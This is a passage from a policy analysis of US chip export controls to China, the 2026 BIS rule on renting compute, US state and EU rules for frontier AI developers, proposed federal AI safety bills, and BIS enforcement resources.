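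Tencent could receive 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved buyers also included Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with links to the Chinese military. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the records marked the orders "not shipped".

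*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia said in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", which suggests that some shipped after May, but neither Nvidia nor the committee said how many.

Deliveries were slow partly because of Chinese policy. In January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. The US conditions may also have slowed deliveries. The January rule caps shipments to China and Macau at half of US shipments, so delivering all 879,868 chips would have required US shipments of about 1.76 million units of the same products.

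The American rule became much less strict, but shipments did not rise, at least until May, so delivery figures alone would not show the change. The licences nonetheless gave Beijing more control over later shipments, since it could let approved chips in when it wanted them.

### The case for controlled sales and the case against

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang has made the related argument that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can sell in volume and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter limits. The H200 was also a generation behind Blackwell, the Nvidia chip family that Trump has said he does not want China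 to buy.

Mast replied that Chinese private companies buy American chips for uses that end up helping China's armed forces. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Mast's committee in January that Congress should reverse the policy and "put durable guardrails in place". Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, later doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review before approving so many chips. Nvidia answered that the licences had strict conditions and limited volumes.

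The argument that controlled sales would hold Huawei back depends on Chinese companies being free to choose Nvidia. Beijing's instructions to them suggest that it will protect Huawei's market to some extent whatever Washington does, so the sales would have less effect than their supporters hope. Chinese firms also kept renting Blackwell chips abroad, which suggests that domestic chips did not meet their needs. That supports the critics' view that American chips would give China something it can't easily make itself.

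The critics have the better case on the H200, although the harm they feared had not happened by May. Their case is weaker over the long run, because Chinese chipmakers may improve faster without American competition. A few months of blocked or approved sales are not enough to show whether they will.

### Renting chips: the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). These include companies whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The restricted countries are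 Macau and the 24 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

The limit works out at about 750 H100s:

1. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832.
2. 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758.
3. A data centre can therefore provide 757 H100s, or 11,984,824 TPP, without crossing the limit. One more takes the total to 12,000,656.

The limit is 757 chips for the H200, as for the H100, but only 333 for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000. At their theoretical peak speed, 757 H100s would take about five months to reach the European training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At a more realistic 40% of peak, they would take over a year. The limit allows research and serving modest numbers of users, but not training the largest models at a competitive pace.

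BIS counts sites together if they share resources and workloads as one system, so splitting work across them doesn't avoid the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a company inside one. If a data centre won't supply enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the chip seller knew of a violation.

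BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, but chips going there already needed a licence under the 2023 rule. BIS threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their exports to the United States.

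Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports (The National Law Review, 2026), but they are not exempt from the limit on renting. A second exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. This exemption could be hard to enforce because an operator can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a model.

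Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Katten, the text of the rule exempts recommendation systems, but BIS's introduction implies that their operators need a licence after the 90 days.

The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its control on model weights and several of its exceptions. Although the Trump administration had promised to scrap the Biden-era rule, BIS kept a small part of it: an exception for companies that manufacture with advanced chips, and a provision that extends American control over foreign-made AI chips to the whole world.

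WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is loose because the older figure of 26.9 million TPP was the amount of hardware a buyer could import in a year, whereas the new one is the amount of computing a data centre can rent out.

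Companies reacted within days. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, because the rule also tightened checks on foundries, which make chips for other companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips.

### Does BIS have the power to regulate renting?

The 2018 act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing power, because someone who rents a chip by the hour doesn't receive the chip. It now treats a change in what a data centre does with its chips as a transfer within the country, for which it can demand a licence. This theory lets BIS regulate how the hardware is used without claiming control over the rental service itself.

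WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 act supports every part of the rule. BIS had supported another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more power. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. Data centre operators would find it hard to challenge the rule, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from much of the ordinary court review of agency decisions. They could still argue that BIS has exceeded its powers.

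BIS also says the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule has always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company bought them or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that read the rule differently may have been breaking it for three years, and BIS has invited them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. If BIS acts on them, companies may become more cautious about gaps in future rules but will also find it harder to know what the current rules allow.

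The origin of the rule may affect how firmly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The officials who must now decide on licences work in a department that apparently did not want credit for the text.

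### Congress and the defence bill

All the changes so far have come from the executive branch. In 2025 Congress considered adding the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and the final bill did not include it.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. By then Huang had also admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. American officials reportedly suspected the executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has said he never believed this, and Beijing calls the allegations unfounded. Members of both parties used the scandal to push for three bills. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that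 the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill already contained all three.

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, limits on renting them abroad, more power for Congress over licences |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Pressure on allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, followed by American controls if they don't |

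On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed to put the bills into the final package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the bills had changed little, apart from one concession to equipment makers. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but the new version would let them do so with American permission. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for decades, and the final text was not yet public.

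Eastland describes the most important provision as a ban on Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as a permanent ban. If the shorter version becomes law at the turn of the year and Congress doesn't extend it, the ban could end in mid-2028, before the next presidential election.

The original AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days' notice of each licence, as it gets for arms sales. Congress has never managed to stop an arms sale that way over a president's veto. A ban written into the statute would be much harder for a president to avoid. The Trump administration had not endorsed the bills by mid-November, but the White House had contributed the language on renting chips abroad.

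Industry executives say mandatory tracking would discourage buyers and leave more of the world market to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Republican leaders had their own reason to pass the limits in December, since they could then settle the terms before the Democrats took over in January. This resembles Moe's account of politicians who write detailed statutes because they expect to lose power.

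### Erosion or swings?

The table scores each change on legal force and strictness, and the scores are rough judgements. For legal force, 0 is an announcement, 1 is a letter or licence that binds only the companies that receive it, 2 is a published regulation and 3 is a statute. Strictness is positive for tightening and negative for loosening, and its size is 2 for a large change in what foreign buyers could legally obtain and 1 for a smaller one.

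| Date | Change | Legal force | Change in strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips to China | 2 | +2 |
| October 2023 | Wider technical tests, more countries | 2 | +2 |
| December 2024 | Limits on memory and chipmaking tools | 2 | +1 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | 2 | +2 (on paper) |
| April 2025 | H20 halt | 1 | +1 |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule left unenforced | 0 | −2 |
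| July–August 2025 | H20 licences for a 15% share | 1 | −1 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, 25% charge | 2 | −2 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting, five more countries | 2 | +1 |

The November rule gets only +1 because BIS will review applications to exceed the rental limit case by case. If BIS refuses most of them, +2 would be fairer. The defence bill is absent because it wasn't yet law, but its chip provisions would be the first entry to score 3.

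Six of the nine changes tightened the controls, so they did not steadily erode over the whole period. The government did loosen them three times in a row between May 2025 and January 2026, and an observer in February 2026 could easily have predicted that it would loosen the rest. The November 2026 rule tightened them again under the same president.

The most powerful Nvidia data-centre chip that a Chinese buyer could hope to obtain legally gives another way to test the two readings.

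| Period | Chip | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 2023 | H800, no licence needed | 15,832 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20, no licence needed | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | Only chips weaker than the H20 | below 2,368 |
| August to December 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,832 |

By this measure, the best chip Chinese companies could buy got worse and then returned to its 2023 level. Access is still more restricted than it was in 2023, because buyers now need a licence and the H200 has less than half the TPP of a B200, whereas the H800 matched the TPP of the best chip Nvidia sold at the time. But the H200 has more memory and faster connections than the H800, so TPP understates what Chinese companies gained.

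Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". This is right about their scope, which began with shipments to China and now also includes memory, foundries, third countries and rented computing. It is less convincing about how much the controls deny to China, because the November rule left open the route for exporting H200s there. BIS approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba alone, about 99 times as many as a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

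The record therefore looks more like swings between tightening and loosening than gradual erosion, but some parts of the policy have changed much more than others. The licence requirement for fast chips going to China has stayed in force since 2022, through a change of president and two trade negotiations. Officials have also kept the presumption of denial for Nvidia's newest chips. The rules for older chips, which earn American companies money and which officials can more easily present as harmless, have changed most often.

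BIS usually tightened the rules after companies had found a way around them, while loosening followed lobbying by industry, complaints from allies or bargaining with Beijing. The November rule followed a scandal, but Chinese companies had already been renting chips abroad for years, so the scandal may have determined the rule's timing more than its content.

Four years and two administrations are too few to establish how regular such swings are. All four changes under Biden made the controls stricter, at least on paper, and all three loosenings came under Trump, so the record doesn't show how much of the loosening was due to the change of president and how much to rising costs.

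## The record of conditions on developers in the United States and the European Union

Chip export licences mostly bind sellers and foreign buyers, whereas this section covers rules for the companies that train the largest models at home. Between 2023 and early 2026, American lawmakers required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but left out provisions that would have let a government stop a training run or a release. The European Union kept such a power and brought it into force on time. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two models off the public market without a new statute, ten days after the president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

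### Biden's reporting order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

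The order burdened developers little at first, because they didn't need permission to go ahead and no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed it. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry. This let him impose the reporting duty without a vote in Congress, but it also let his successor end it without one.

The order's know-your-customer duty for cloud companies never took effect. Biden told Commerce to propose a rule that would also make providers report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Commerce published that proposal in January 2024 and a second one, to make developers' reports quarterly, in September 2024. It had finished neither rule when Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The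 revocation did not by itself rule out the cloud proposal, which also rested on an order Trump had signed at the end of his first term.

The 10²⁶ threshold remained in use after Biden's order ended. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, traces the high training thresholds in later American bills to that order. California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ in their laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The threshold had covered almost nobody in 2023, but by the time these states adopted it, the federal duty had ended and the largest developers were training models above it.

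### What California and New York left out

California's first attempt was much stricter than Biden's order. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists some of its most disputed provisions. Developers would have been liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and would have had to build in a way to shut a model down completely. Cloud providers would have had to check the identity and purpose of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

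California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a bill based on size and cost would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold can't have been the decisive objection. The two bills differ far more in what they require of companies above it, and companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047.

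New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, who enacted them in 2026. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final act bases its main duties on a company's revenue, as California's law does, instead of its spending on training compute, which the June version used.

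| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE, final version (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | No | No |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | No | No |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional | Optional |
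| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeats |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a training run that used $1 billion of compute, a hundred times the maximum in either law that passed. New York kept one stricter term, requiring developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

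California's SB 53 kept only one of SB 1047's ideas about the supply of compute, a plan for a public computing cluster that researchers could use, and dropped the part of the bill that would have withheld compute. The federal cloud rule was also unfinished, so no American law required cloud companies to check who was training large models until BIS addressed the problem through export controls in November 2026. The BIS rule doesn't limit American developers, who can still rent as much compute as they like, and no one is required to ask why they want it.

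CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. This probably makes the laws that passed more durable. Large developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily before SB 53, so the law adds little to their costs and they have little reason to campaign for its repeal. Its closeness to existing practice also limits what it can achieve, because a developer that publishes a plan and reports its incidents can train and release whatever it wants.

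Some of the discarded provisions have come back. California's legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed them, and New York's bill lost its audit requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Illinois then adopted an audit requirement in SB 315, with annual audits beginning in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. The Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that Newsom signed an order in the weeks before the 2026 midterm elections to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, also found that the "kill switch" had lost support. But in July a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most advanced systems.

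### Washington against the states

The state laws have also survived federal attempts to remove them. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to strip it from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it found "onerous" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". California's law took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

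The administration had more success against a bill that had not yet passed. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, another transparency bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many things can decide a primary, so the result is weak evidence of how voters felt about the bill. In Utah, a letter was enough to stop a bill in a friendly legislature, whereas California's law was already in force and could be removed only by Congress, the courts or California itself.

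Congress has since moved away from overriding state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators signed a letter against it. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. By December, none of the main federal bills on frontier AI would override stricter state laws.

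### Why the EU kept one date and moved another

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, applied from 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

For the largest models, the process works like this:

1. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or will pass it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size.
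2. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.
3. The developer must test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.
4. If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents and test the model itself.
5. It can then tell the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

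A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also withdraw a model, so continued access to the European market depends on compliance, a condition that no American state law imposes. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and a wider range of harms than any American state law.

The European Union postponed the act's duties on high-risk systems. These are systems that make or influence important decisions about people, for example in hiring, education or credit, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on systems used in decisions about people were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and delayed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It also moved the duties on AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

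Lobbying alone doesn't explain why the EU postponed one set of duties and not the other. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in both. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed a delay for high-risk systems only.

Its main justification was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company making recruitment software, for example, was supposed to show compliance largely by following European standards, and the standards bodies were far behind schedule. The duties on general-purpose models relied instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support. They finished it in July 2025, about two months late but before the duties began. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

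The high-risk duties would also have applied to thousands of European firms and public bodies, many of them small, while only a few developers, most of them American, train models above 10²⁵ operations. The European firms had established trade associations and national governments to lobby for them, and a European politician had little to gain from sparing an American company a duty it had already agreed to. Olson's reasoning would have favored the developers, since it implies that a few rich companies should lobby more effectively than thousands of scattered ones.

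Timing probably mattered too. When the Commission proposed the delay, the general-purpose duties had already applied for more than three months, and companies had hired people and written documents to comply. Nobody yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so firms that had prepared early would lose only their head start if those duties were postponed. The AI Diffusion Rule also failed before anyone had to comply with it.

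Of these explanations, the missing standards seem the most important, because the Commission had turned down the same companies' request four months earlier. But a government that wants a rule badly enough can usually find a substitute for a late standard, as the Commission did with its code of practice. The general-purpose duties have also not faced their hardest test, which is whether the Commission would withdraw a popular American model over Washington's objections. By December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

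### The American turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, and gave access only to selected organisations. Until then the Trump administration had treated AI safety rules mainly as an obstacle. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, now said it was considering an order under which such models would be released after they had "been proven safe". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

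Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was milder than Hassett had suggested. It invited developers to let the government test their most capable models for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). It also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That wording prevents officials from using the order as a basis for licensing, but doesn't stop them from using powers they hold under other laws.

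On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS describes a directive that blocked access for people who weren't US citizens, while the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the public lost access altogether. Both accounts can be true, because a company that sells a service online can't easily confirm every customer's citizenship and may have to close the service to comply.

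The Commerce Department's export powers come mainly from the 2018 act behind its chip controls. The act treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is hard to apply to a model that customers use remotely, because they receive answers while the model stays in an American data centre, much as a rented chip does. But Commerce could act in a day, as it can with chip rules, and argue about its legal authority later.

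The administration lifted the controls around the start of July, about three weeks after imposing them, ending what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a standoff. There were still no public requirements that a model had to meet to be released, so other developers could not learn from Anthropic's experience what would satisfy the government.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The request delayed general release by at least twelve days.

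### Voluntary or not

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that this amounts to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It concedes that no single step created such a system, but says officials were in effect deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. Once the government had punished one company, a request to the next carried an implied threat. The think tank's larger worry is that an administration could abuse secret rules by giving one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other's, or by holding back a company while letting its competitor go ahead.

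The administration says that developers cooperate by choice, and the text of the June order supports this. It completed the framework for testing models in early August but did not publish it. In September, after several heads of AI companies had urged slower development, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two weeks later he and the leaders of the largest companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety principles with no legal force. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he called it "morally binding".

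The case of GPT-5.6 supports the Center for American Progress's argument better than the controls on Anthropic do. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so the June controls could have been partly a result of that dispute. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government had no comparable dispute with OpenAI, yet OpenAI also changed its plans and waited. Two cases within a month are still weak evidence of a system. A much better test would be a developer that refused such a request and released its model anyway.

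The 2026 requirement for approval before release had very little legal force, but the government enforced it at least once, and a second company complied within weeks. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had full legal force but was never enforced. The approval requirement could be strict for as long as officials care about it, but it is also easy to abandon, since a president who lost interest would have nothing to repeal and might not need to announce the change. Nobody outside the government could easily tell that it had ended, because the framework was never public.

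*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the latest demand came from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group Trump set up in the autumn, which told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. External audits were already among the accord's principles, and the demand added a deadline. On paper this was a significant tightening, because California and New York had both declined to require such audits by law. But a developer that missed the deadline would break no statute, and one that hired a lenient auditor might satisfy the demand completely. Apart from the companies' wish to look responsible, the main reason to expect compliance is the threat of another measure like the June controls.

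### Three bills in Congress

Several members of Congress wanted to replace these informal arrangements with law. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without that testing. Developers would not need approval or have to fix what the agency found. King & Spalding calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

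By early December, three bills went further. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government can stop one | Limits on development inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It can block a dangerous model | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No advanced model may be released without approval | No |
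| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | CAISI may require them |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as the safety portion of the Great American AI Act. In that version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's development of AI if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would also have to submit to review by independent organisations licensed by the government. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers could keep up with it. The verifiers would also have a financial interest in keeping the law in place, although developers might prefer to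 hire the least demanding of them.

Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. It would let stricter state laws stand and, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their own successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, who had been the bill's most important Republican supporter, had not yet signed on to this stricter version. In September he had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

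Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Schiff argues that voluntary promises can't last because a company that takes more care than its rivals risks falling behind. A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies, but not against competitors in China.

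Only the SAFE AI Act would allow limits on compute itself. It would let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capability, or limits "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs include compute, so a future CAISI could cap how much a company uses. The agency could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Without the tests before internal use, a developer could comply with a release rule while using an unapproved model to build the next one.

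But the bill would permit, not require, CAISI to set these limits. The agency's history suggests that its decision would depend heavily on politics. Biden founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 to remove the word "safety". A director who disliked limits on development could leave the power unused without asking Congress to amend the law.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Because Maloy is a Republican, the bill was the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy welcomed the room it left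 for Utah, where the White House had helped defeat HB 286 nine months earlier.

None of the three bills had become law by early December, and any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass a bill, and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes and so would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans may be willing to support a bill. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, as hoping for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". But in return they may want narrower duties or a return to overriding state laws, which a Senate draft had still proposed in September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI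 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The starting dates could matter as much as the votes. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other duties would begin 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed the bill after 20 July 2027, most of it would start under the next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029. Companies would have had 18 months to lobby for changes before spending much on compliance, and the new administration could decline to enforce duties that nobody was used to yet. The June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act allowed less time, requiring the first independent audits within a year of enactment. But an earlier start would give the new regulator less time to hire staff and write standards, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties largely because its standards weren't ready.

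## Enforcement data and models of how a compute limit wears out

Any new AI regulator would need staff to enforce its rules, and BIS is already short of staff for chip licences. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. A compute limit can also wear out even if it is perfectly enforced, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

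### Money, officers and checks

Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026. The administration had asked for $303 million. According to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), Kessler wanted the money partly for nearly 200 enforcement agents and partly to increase the number of export control officers, who check on buyers abroad, from 12 to 30.

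The administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request would pay for 290 new agents and raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, or 92% of the request, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

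The same administration had made it easier to sell the H200 to China, so a government can strengthen enforcement while it loosens the rule. A licence requirement stays in force until somebody changes it, but Congress has to approve money for enforcement every year. A government could therefore weaken the controls quietly by asking for less money and leaving the text of the rule unchanged.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. In these checks, officials confirm that a buyer is genuine and has the goods it ordered. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed at embassies did about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 such officers all year, each did an average of about 135 checks, or two to three a week.

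BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, roughly 17 for every check it made. The ratio is rough because a check can also concern goods that needed no licence. It also covers all controlled products, so the rate of checks for AI chips could be higher or lower. Critics thought the computer checks of the 1990s were inadequate, although officials checked 27% of the machines in the first year.

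Officials can also remove conditions one licence at a time. Other departments review many applications and often agree on conditions with BIS, for instance for technology going to China. In June 2025, GAO recommended that BIS consult those departments before removing an agreed condition, even one BIS considers redundant, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Licences are usually confidential, so the public would rarely notice such a change.

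### Longer waits for licences

| BIS measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | nearly 38,000 (fiscal 2023) | about 30,500 (2025) |
| Average processing time | 38 days (fiscal 2023) | 62 days (2025) |
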